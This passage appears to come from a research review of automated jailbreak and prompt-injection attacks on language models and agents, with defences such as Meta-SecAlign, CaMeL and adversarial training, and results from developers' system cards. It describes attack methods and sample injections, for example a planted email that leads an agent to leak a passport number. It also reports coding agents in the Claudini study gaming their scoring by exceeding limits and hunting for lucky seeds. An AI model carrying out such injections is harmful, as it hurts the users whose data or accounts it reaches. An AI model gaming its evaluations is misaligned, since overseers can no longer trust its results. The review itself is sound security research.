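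Another precaution is to check the judges against human labels before the search begins. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, did this at Microsoft with 1,100 replies that people had labelled. They used three judge models from different companies and counted a jailbreak as successful if at least two judges agreed that it was. With instructions from an existing benchmark, on average only 66.5% of the replies that the judges flagged as harmful were harmful according to the human labels. The judges often failed to distinguish discussing a harmful topic from helping someone cause harm. New instructions raised this share to 91.3%, but the share of harmful replies that the judges caught fell from 90.6% to 86.0%.

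About one pass in eleven was still wrong, a rate measured on other people's jailbreaks. The same three judges then scored the search for up to 150 rounds and also judged its final results, so their error rate on the replies it selected could be higher.

### Three success rates for one defence

Meta-SecAlign has become a common test for attacks, partly because anyone can download it. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, built on the earlier SecAlign method, which trains a model on pairs of good and bad responses. In one example, the user wants a recipe for the dish named in a document. The document names an omelette and then asks about the origins of yoga. The good response is a recipe, and the bad one is about yoga. Training minimises

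loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad)) ] )

where p is the probability that the model now gives to a response, p₀ is the probability before training, β is a positive constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the bad response to the good one.

SecAlign's training examples nearly always put the injected question at the end of the document. Large models trained this way learned to ignore the last instruction in the prompt, even when it came from the user. This resembles the shortcuts that Wang and colleagues found. In one test, such a model obeyed none of the injections in AgentDojo but completed only 15.5% of the user tasks. Putting about half of the training injections at the start of the document raised task completion to 84.5% and the attack success rate to 1.9%.

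Three later studies attacked the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign and reported very different success rates. In one, Xin Chen and colleagues trained AutoInject's small attacker model during the attack. (Sizhe Chen led the work on Meta-SecAlign.) Nasr and colleagues ran another, and *Claudini* (2026), by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, used a gradient-based attack.

| | AutoInject | Nasr and colleagues | *Claudini* |
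|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 21.88% | 96% | 100% |
| Goal | An exact action by an agent | An exact action by an agent | The output "Hacked" |
| Test cases | 32 of AgentDojo's hardest task pairs | 80 AgentDojo task pairs | 50 ordinary instructions |
| Attacker's access | Whether each task succeeded | The target's full output | Weights and gradients |
| Budget per case | 260 queries | 800 queries | 10^18 operations |
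| Source of candidates | A model with 1.5 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A gradient search program |

All three groups cite the July 2025 paper for the model, so a different model version is unlikely to explain the gap. The test cases differ much more. With no attack, Meta-SecAlign completed 84.5% of the user tasks in its developers' test, 73.2% in the test by Nasr and colleagues and 37.5% of those that Xin Chen and colleagues selected. An agent that can't complete difficult tasks for its user may also fail at those an attacker sets.

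The number of queries probably matters less than it seems. At least half of Nasr and colleagues' successes on this model took 37 queries or fewer, so their search would have passed 40% well before AutoInject's limit of 260. Their stronger attacker model, their access to the target's output and the easier tasks are more likely causes. When Xin Chen and colleagues gave an evolutionary search AutoInject's small model and limited access, it did about as well as AutoInject on small open targets.

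AutoInject succeeded 7 times out of 32, so its true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 39%. In the same test, one of the six templates succeeded once and the other five never did.

The 100% success rate in *Claudini* comes from a different and easier test. The attacker can compute gradients and only has to make a model output one fixed word, not make an agent send a particular email. The compute budget is also large. At about two operations per weight for each token, 10^18 operations are enough for some 70,000 runs of a 70-billion-parameter model on a 100-token prompt. Older gradient methods with tuned settings already succeeded 82% of the time in this test, so most of the difference between 22% and 100% is not due to *Claudini*'s new methods.

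In all three studies, Meta-SecAlign was much less secure than its static success rate suggests. The studies don't show which attack is best, because nobody has run all three attacks on the same goals with the same access and budget.

### Agents that rewrite the search program

In *Claudini* (March 2026), Panfilov and colleagues had coding agents improve the search program, which researchers normally write. Their main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code. It started with 33 published attack methods, their results and a script that scored new methods under a fixed computing budget. In each round, the agent read the earlier results, wrote a new version of the search, ran it and used the score to decide what to try next.

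The practice task had no harmful content. The search had to find 15 tokens that would make a small open model output ten tokens that had been chosen at random. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so a method can do well only by searching well. The agent worked on three models in turn over about 100 experiments, none of which involved Meta-SecAlign or prompt injection.

For comparison, the researchers used a standard tuning program to adjust the settings of 25 older methods, with 100 trials for each. The agent beat their best result by its sixth experiment and later reached a loss about ten times lower. Its best method succeeded on all 50 Meta-SecAlign test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned older method. With so few cases, the true success rate could be as low as about 93%, but the lead over 82% is unlikely to be chance. The agents' methods also beat the older ones in a separate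 test on an OpenAI safety classifier.

Most of the improvement came from merging parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas mainly helped the search when it got stuck, for example by changing some tokens at random when the loss had stopped falling. Opus 4.6 did much better when it started with the full library of older methods, reaching a lowest training loss of 0.12, compared with 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. In the GCG-only run it could still search the internet, and it found one of the missing methods there.

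The agents also exploited the scoring. The input was longer than the target text, so GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's Codex, started the search with the target already in the input. This method got an excellent score on the practice task but did worse than the older methods on Meta-SecAlign. In another run, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began exceeding the length limit and looking for random seeds that happened to score well. These tricks lowered the training loss but did not help on new targets, so the researchers scored every method on targets the agents had never seen.

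### Searching over attack strategies

Gautam and colleagues applied the same idea to readable jailbreaks in April 2026. Methods such as PAIR revise individual requests by a procedure that people wrote in advance. In AutoRISE, a coding agent edits the procedure. It can change which techniques the program uses, how it combines them and which ones it tries on which target. After each edit, the program runs for five minutes against the target models, and the agent keeps the edit if the score rises. The score is

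S = 0.6 · success + 0.1 · (diversity + novelty + categories + targets)

where every term lies between 0 and 1. The last two terms measure how many kinds of harm and how many targets the successful attacks cover. Suppose that two strategies cover everything. One succeeds 80% of the time, with a diversity of 0.4 and a novelty of 0.5, and scores 0.77. The other succeeds 75% of the time, with 0.5 and 0.9, and scores 0.79, so the agent would prefer it despite its lower success rate.

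Gautam and colleagues tested whether it matters how freely the agent can edit the program. They ran three versions for 30 rounds each against GPT-4.1. In the first, the agent could change only numerical settings, and the success rate averaged 46% over the last 13 rounds. In the second, it could also add new templates, and the average rose to 64%. In the third, it had full control of the program, and the average reached 79%. The best single rounds of the last two versions were almost equal, at 83% and 85%, so full control helped mainly by keeping the rate high. They seem to have run each version only once, and repeated runs might shift these averages.

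AutoRISE also produced two sets of 200 jailbreaks. The first came from a search on four older models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. On five models that the search had not used, this set succeeded an average of 40% of the time, compared with 23% for the best existing set. Much of that lead comes from GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model related to one that the search had targeted. Without that model, the averages are 28% and 19.5%.

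The second set came from a search on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. It succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, where existing sets reached at most 1.4%, and 26.8% of the time on o4-mini, where they reached at most 11%. The comparison favours AutoRISE because it had adapted to these two models, while the older sets are static. A jailbreak that had worked on GPT-5.4 worked again only about 29% of the time.

Together, the two searches cost 116 dollars and took about 15 hours. The first found jailbreaks for about 7 cents each and the second for about 29 cents, with more than half of the money spent on the judges. At these prices, few developers could call an adaptive test too expensive.

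### Should every defence face an automated researcher?

Panfilov and colleagues argue that research by agents should be the minimum test for any new defence, and that a defence which fails it has no credible claim to robustness. The second claim is easy to accept, because if an attack works, it doesn't matter who or what designed it.

Their evidence that agents are *necessary* is weaker. Older methods with tuned settings already broke Meta-SecAlign in 82% of cases, which was enough to refute a claim of near-complete security. The agent also never adapted its method to Meta-SecAlign, so the experiment only tested better general-purpose search. Their proposal calls for an agent that studies a particular defence and designs an attack for it, which the experiment didn't test. Stronger evidence would be a defence that an agent can break but a well-tuned conventional search can't.

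*Claudini*'s methods need gradients, so outsiders can't use them to test a closed model. The result would also depend on the agent, so a defence could pass with one agent and fail with another, or fail a year later. The best legitimate method from GPT-5.5 reached 92% on Meta-SecAlign, while those from Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, an open model, reached 100%. Developers would need to report which agent they used, how many runs it had and how much computing they allowed.

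Passing such a test would prove little, because agents mostly recombine known attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider surviving automated attacks necessary but not sufficient, and warn developers against making it their target. A developer who adjusts a defence until one agent fails has again prepared for only one attacker. They also recommend that developers try to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to try.

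The SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign papers made more modest claims than their low attack success rates might suggest. *SecAlign* stated that the method was not a complete solution, and proposed using optimised injections during training. The 2026 revision of the Meta-SecAlign paper describes the work as an initial step towards secure agents, and claims that it is generally more secure than SecAlign against static attacks and GCG. This is compatible with the 96% attack success rate that Nasr and colleagues found, since a defence can improve on its predecessor and still fail against a stronger search.

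Developers of newer defences have begun to run adaptive tests themselves. *APEX* (2026), which protects agents at the point where they act, optimises three kinds of attack separately against each defence it compares. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests its method with six adaptive attacks. The most successful, an evolutionary search, had a success rate of 7.5% on one small open model and 5% on another. Nobody has yet reported an independent test of these newer defences like the one that raised the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign from 2% to 96%.

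Such tests often allow the attacker few attempts. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) gave its attacker three rounds of revision against the finished defence. Attacks on private data then succeeded 8.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% without the defence. For another kind of attack, the success rate fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* allows up to ten rounds. If a round is a single query, that is fewer than the 13 queries Nasr and colleagues typically needed to break Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence.

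## Since late 2025: developers attack their own models to train and test them

An adaptive search finds wordings that the target obeys, and the target's developer can use them as training data. The developer trains the target to ignore those commands, runs the search again on the new version, and trains on whatever it finds. Researchers call this adversarial training. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both reported using it on their commercial models.

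### Why the search has to continue

A developer could also collect injections once and train on them until the target ignores them all. Let θ stand for the target's weights, M_θ for the target with those weights, and D for the collection, in which each wording x comes with its goal g. The two kinds of training aim at different things:

fixed collection: minimise over θ: average over (x, g) in D of r(M_θ(x), g)

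continued search: minimise over θ: average over g of [ max over x of r(M_θ(x), g) ]

In practice, developers use smoother losses than r. They also have to reward the target for doing the user's task, because otherwise a model that ignored everyone, including the user, would get a perfect score.

Suppose a target outputs 42 in response to 60% of fake grading protocols and 30% of false prerequisites, and the collection contains only grading protocols. Training on the collection lowers the first rate to zero. Further training on it would then be no help, but the target may still obey false prerequisites as often as before. A new search against the trained target would drop grading protocols, because they no longer work, and would eventually find the false prerequisites.

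A fixed collection of attacks also leaves shortcuts in place, such as the SecAlign models' tendency to ignore whatever comes last in the input. A search that can place its command anywhere has a good chance of exposing such a tendency.

In practice, though, no search finds the maximum in the second formula, so the target learns to resist only the attacks its attacker can find. If the attacker writes everything in one style, as RL-Hammer's attackers did, the training data is nearly as narrow as a fixed collection. The attacker also needs a reward for every goal it practises. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no single grader covers every goal an injection might have, which had made injections hard for earlier automated methods.

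### One round of the loop on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacked Gemini 2.0 and used the results to train Gemini 2.5. In the tests, a user shares something private with the agent, such as a passport number, and later asks it to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contains an injection. The attack succeeds if the agent calls a function that sends the private information to the attacker. The attacker never sees the conversation, so the same injection has to work in many different conversations.

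Shi and colleagues ran three searches. In Actor-Critic, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that the target will make the desired call. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that raise this probability. The third is a version of TAP that sees only the target's output. Scores from a judge model did not help TAP here, because the agent either made the call or didn't. Shi and colleagues replaced them with a graded score, edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn the target's output into the desired call. If the goal is to write 42 in cell B7, a call that writes 42 in B6 is one character away, while a refusal is dozens away.

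Against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, at least one search succeeded on more than 70% of test conversations in every setting, and a highly successful injection cost less than 10 dollars to find. Another program then used the successful injections as examples and wrote thousands more. To get good responses for the training data, Shi and colleagues added a warning to the prompt and kept the responses in which the model did the user's task and ignored the injection. They trained Gemini 2.5 on the result, with the email function in the training data and the calendar function left out. New searches on Gemini 2.5 gave these success rates for stealing a passport number:

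| Function and search | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, measured in percentage points. Most of it comes from Beam Search, which uses random tokens. For the two searches that write readable text, the average drop is about 29 points, and TAP remained almost as successful on the calendar function. The comparison also mixes the effect of the training with that of a new model generation. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability worked against the training, because they had found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

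Before these searches, they had tried Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They say that without the new searches they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. The 1,799 prompts used different functions from the new searches, so the 18% and 94.6% success rates are not directly comparable.

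Adding a warning after the untrusted text lowered TAP's success on the calendar function from 94.6% to 6.2%. On Gemini 2.0, the warning had already lowered it to 10.8% without adversarial training, so the warning seems to account for most of the drop. The warning was an instruction not to reveal the user's private information, which suits this test very well but would hinder users who want an agent to send their passport number to an airline.

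### The attacker for ChatGPT Atlas

Google's searches started from scratch against each model. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, like RL-Hammer's. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type in the user's accounts.

Before the attacker commits to an injection, it can test a candidate in a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. Suppose the goal is to make the agent enter 42 in a form. Learning only that the injection failed would help the attacker little, but the record might show that the agent read the command and dismissed it as irrelevant to the user's task, and the attacker could address that in its next candidate. OpenAI hides this reasoning from users, so its own attacker has an advantage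 over outsiders.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. The user later asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, and the agent finds the email and sends the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI reports that the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it used strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. The company doesn't list those strategies, so outsiders can't judge how new they were.

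OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks, prioritizing those that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users along with stronger safeguards around the model. The post gives no success rates from before or after the update. It says that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had issued a similar warning earlier that month.

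Some outside experts doubted that the approach addressed the root of the problem. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), thinks automated testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying dynamic. He wants clearer limits on what an agent may do and whose instructions it should follow. Training doesn't provide such limits, but a developer can use both.

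### Attacker and defenders that learn together

In July 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-Red, an attacker model that it had trained with as much computing power as some of its largest runs for improving finished base models. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-Red learned by self-play, training at the same time as a varied group of defending models instead of in separate rounds. This probably eases the sparse-reward problem, since an attacker can score against defenders that are still weak and then improve along with them. Having several defenders also reduces the attacker's reward for exploiting the quirks of one.

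gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* gives its success rate as 84%, compared with 13% for human testers. As with the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, such a comparison depends heavily on how many attempts each side had. One of GPT-Red's discoveries was an injection that poses as part of the target's own reasoning, a weakness that Ye and colleagues also measured. People are still needed for attacks that use images or run over several turns.

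OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections. OpenAI calls an injection "direct" when a user tries to override the developer's instructions, which is closer to what this report calls a jailbreak. GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it had trained against GPT-Red, so this figure partly measures how well it had learned to handle one attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher attack success rates when commands arrived through tools and outside content.

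### What developers report about their newest models

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives two results for injections in outside content. Against OpenAI's own automated attacks, the share of attempts that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often. Attack success fell less, proportionally, in the other test, which used 1,810 attacks selected from competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. With safeguards on, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

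If the 15 attempts were independent and every case equally hard, these rates would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. The lower rate is between a quarter and a third of the higher one, a much smaller reduction than against OpenAI's own attacker. One would expect this if training against an attacker protected best against that attacker and only partly against others, but the tests also differ in other ways.

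Anthropic uses Gray Swan's benchmark as well. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results from the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, which appear here with OpenAI's:

| Model | Reported by | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | – | 16.5% |
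| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | OpenAI | – | 8.5% |

The two companies report different rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps because they used different selections of attacks, so the 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra are not directly comparable. Opus 5 would probably still have the lower rate, since Astra's figure is about four times as high and the two figures for Sol differ by much less than that.

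All of these attacks come from a fixed collection, so the 15 attempts are 15 existing texts that nobody adjusts to the model being tested. Gemini 2.5 did well on old attacks and badly on new ones, and the same could be true of any model in the table.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios when two safeguards were on, one that scans incoming text for hidden commands and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. With only 129 scenarios tested, attacks could still succeed in about 2% of similar ones even with the safeguards on.

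Results also vary with the kind of work an agent does. VentureBeat compares two settings from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the rate for 200 attempts to 57.1%. A rate reported for 15 attempts would fall between the rates for one attempt and for 200.

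A new model does not necessarily improve on the last. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, mentions regressions in jailbreak resistance that led the company to adjust what the model refuses.

### Tests that developers do not control

Gray Swan also publishes a comparison that it funds and keeps editorial control over, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest chance of obeying at least one of 15 injections, at 2.3%, followed closely by the Claude models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Gray Swan also works with several of these developers and has a joint project with Nvidia, whose model still ranked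 last.

The nonprofit FAR.AI ran its own search for jailbreaks. Its July announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes a program that combines more than 60 publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. FAR.AI counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

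| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The last two costs are what FAR.AI spent without success. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor because it used only public techniques, and a trained attacker might well find something this search missed.

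Cisco tested 15 commercial models in conversations where the attacker could respond to refusals. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) and SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* report the results, which mostly concern jailbreaks, although the second title refers to prompt injection. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single messages and 24.7% of the time in conversations. The rate rose from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, but fell from 64.9% to 30.9% for Amazon's Nova Micro, so single-message tests can either understate or overstate how often attacks succeed in conversations.

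### Training on the model's own failures

Few outsiders can run anything like GPT-Red, but there are cheaper ways to train against attacks. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the group that studied role separation) has a small model learn from its own mistakes. The method starts with records of an agent completing a task correctly and injects commands into the tool outputs. At each step, the small model proposes three next actions, some of which may obey the injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then writes reasoning that identifies the injection, compares the proposed actions with the correct one and predicts the result of each.

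Suppose the user wants a hotel booked and a review on the hotel's page tells the agent to email the number 42 to a stranger. The small model proposes sending the email. The written reasoning explains that the user asked only for a booking, that the email would serve somebody else, and that the right step is to check the dates. If H is the record so far, C the reasoning and a the correct action, training minimises

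loss = −log p(C | H) − log p(a | H, C)

so the model learns to produce the reasoning first and then an action that follows from it.

Wang and colleagues tested their new model with RL-Hammer, training a new attacker for each target. On models built from Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker's final success rate was above 60% against Meta-SecAlign and below 20% against the new model. AgentDojo's static attacks had succeeded at nearly the same rate against both, 0.95% for Meta-SecAlign and 1.26% for the new model.

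They also trained versions of Qwen3 8B on the same attacked records with parts of the reasoning removed. RL-Hammer's final success rates were:

| What the model trained on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 17.0% |
| Reasoning without the comparison of actions | 65.0% |
| Correct actions only | 60.0% |

This complicates the case against fixed collections. The injected commands came from just 38 tasks put into a prepared template, and no search ran during training, yet the model resisted an attacker that was not used in its training. The commands in the second and third rows were also fixed, so what a model learns from each example seems to matter as well as how the examples are chosen.

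The attacker trained for 20 passes through its data, half as many as in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Its success rate on the Qwen model was beginning to rise towards the end, so a longer attack might do better. Another limitation is that the test used InjecAgent, where the agent has only one step to get right. Without an attack, the Qwen model completed 51.6% of AgentDojo's user tasks, down from 60.8%, while the Llama model improved from 27.8% to 37.1%. Each change amounts to nine tasks out of 97.

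### Does more reasoning help?

In the same study, turning off the trained Qwen model's reasoning raised the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 1.05% to 14.33%. Reasoning was important to the model's resistance, but perhaps only because the model had always trained with it.

The quantity of reasoning mattered less. The untreated Qwen model used more reasoning tokens, an average of 452 compared with 370, and attacks on it succeeded 16.97% of the time. The version trained only on correct actions was equally vulnerable to RL-Hammer with its reasoning on or off. A model can reason at length about how to carry out an injected command, so extra reasoning helps mainly if the model has learned to check who issued the command.

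Cisco found a larger effect in a commercial model. Attacks over several turns succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 88.3% of the time with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on. That is still a high rate, and the two modes may differ in their safety training as well as in how long they reason. Single attempts through a graphical interface also succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning on. These results fit what Zaremba and colleagues and Wu, Xiang and colleagues concluded, that how much reasoning helps depends on the attack. Reasoning also gives attackers something new to imitate, as GPT-Red's discovery shows.

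### Limiting what an obeyed command can do

The methods described so far try to stop a model from obeying an attacker's instructions. CaMeL, the plan-then-execute defence that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, assumes that a model will sometimes obey them and limits the consequences by dividing the work between two models and an ordinary program.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the room number in Daniel's email and add it to a calendar entry. One model sees only this request and writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the room number and update the entry. A second model reads the email and extracts the number, but it can't use any tools. If the email also orders the agent to send 42 to everyone in the address book, the second model may try to obey, but no message goes out because the program has no step that sends one.

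CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against rules before every action. A rule might allow text from an email into the user's calendar but not into the address line of a payment. These checks are ordinary code, so an attacker can't use wording to get an exception. Microsoft's FIDES tracks the flow of information for the same purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

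The protection covers actions better than content. If Daniel's email falsely gives the room as 42, the calendar will show room 42. An attacker who only wants to bias a summary or a hotel recommendation can often do so without adding a step to the plan.

An agent that plans its actions before reading any outside text runs into a problem when a user says "do what Daniel asks in his email". It must refuse, ask the user to approve each step, or relax its rules. Developers also have to write rules for every tool. Wang and colleagues cite this engineering effort and the loss of generality as reasons to train the model instead. The restrictions may well be worth it for an agent that makes payments, since even attacks that work 1% of the time add up over thousands of attempts. But they could prevent an agent that does open-ended web research from doing much of its work.

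### Whether to publish the attackers

A program that helps a developer find weaknesses can also help a criminal find them. OpenAI will not release GPT-Red, but many academic groups, including Wang and colleagues, publish their code.

One reason to withhold a trained attacker is that anyone could use it without knowing how it works, and developers would need time to train their models against it. As with GCG, blocking the wordings it had already produced would not stop it from producing more.

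However, outsiders can't verify a claim such as GPT-5.6's failure rate of 0.05% without access to the attacker that produced it. Smaller developers, who seem to need the help most, can't train their models against that attacker either. Published attacks have also exposed defenses that only seemed secure. Nasr and colleagues could break Meta-SecAlign and report it because both the model and the methods were open.

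FAR.AI's results support both sides. Two of the four models withstood every combination of public techniques, which suggests that developers can learn to defend against published attacks. The developers of the other two had access to the same research, but attacks broke those models for a few hundred dollars or less, and an attacker can choose the weaker model. The added harm from releasing a new tool depends on how much it improves on the tools anyone can already download. GPT-Red might improve on them a lot, or it might have specialised in OpenAI's models, as RL-Hammer's attackers specialised in the models they were trained against.

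A developer could also share an attacker only with vetted testers, or run it on other companies' models and publish the success rates. Either would allow some outside checking, though the developer would decide who gets to check.

There is little public evidence of criminals using automated wording search. The early attacks on Atlas that Nolan describes were demonstrations by security researchers, who needed only a few words hidden in a document. OpenAI says it can feed techniques from real attackers into its loop, but its Atlas post gives no example of an attacker who automated the search. Such use would be hard to recognise, because a command on a web page looks the same whether a person or a program wrote it, and an attacker who practises on an open model makes all the failed attempts in private.
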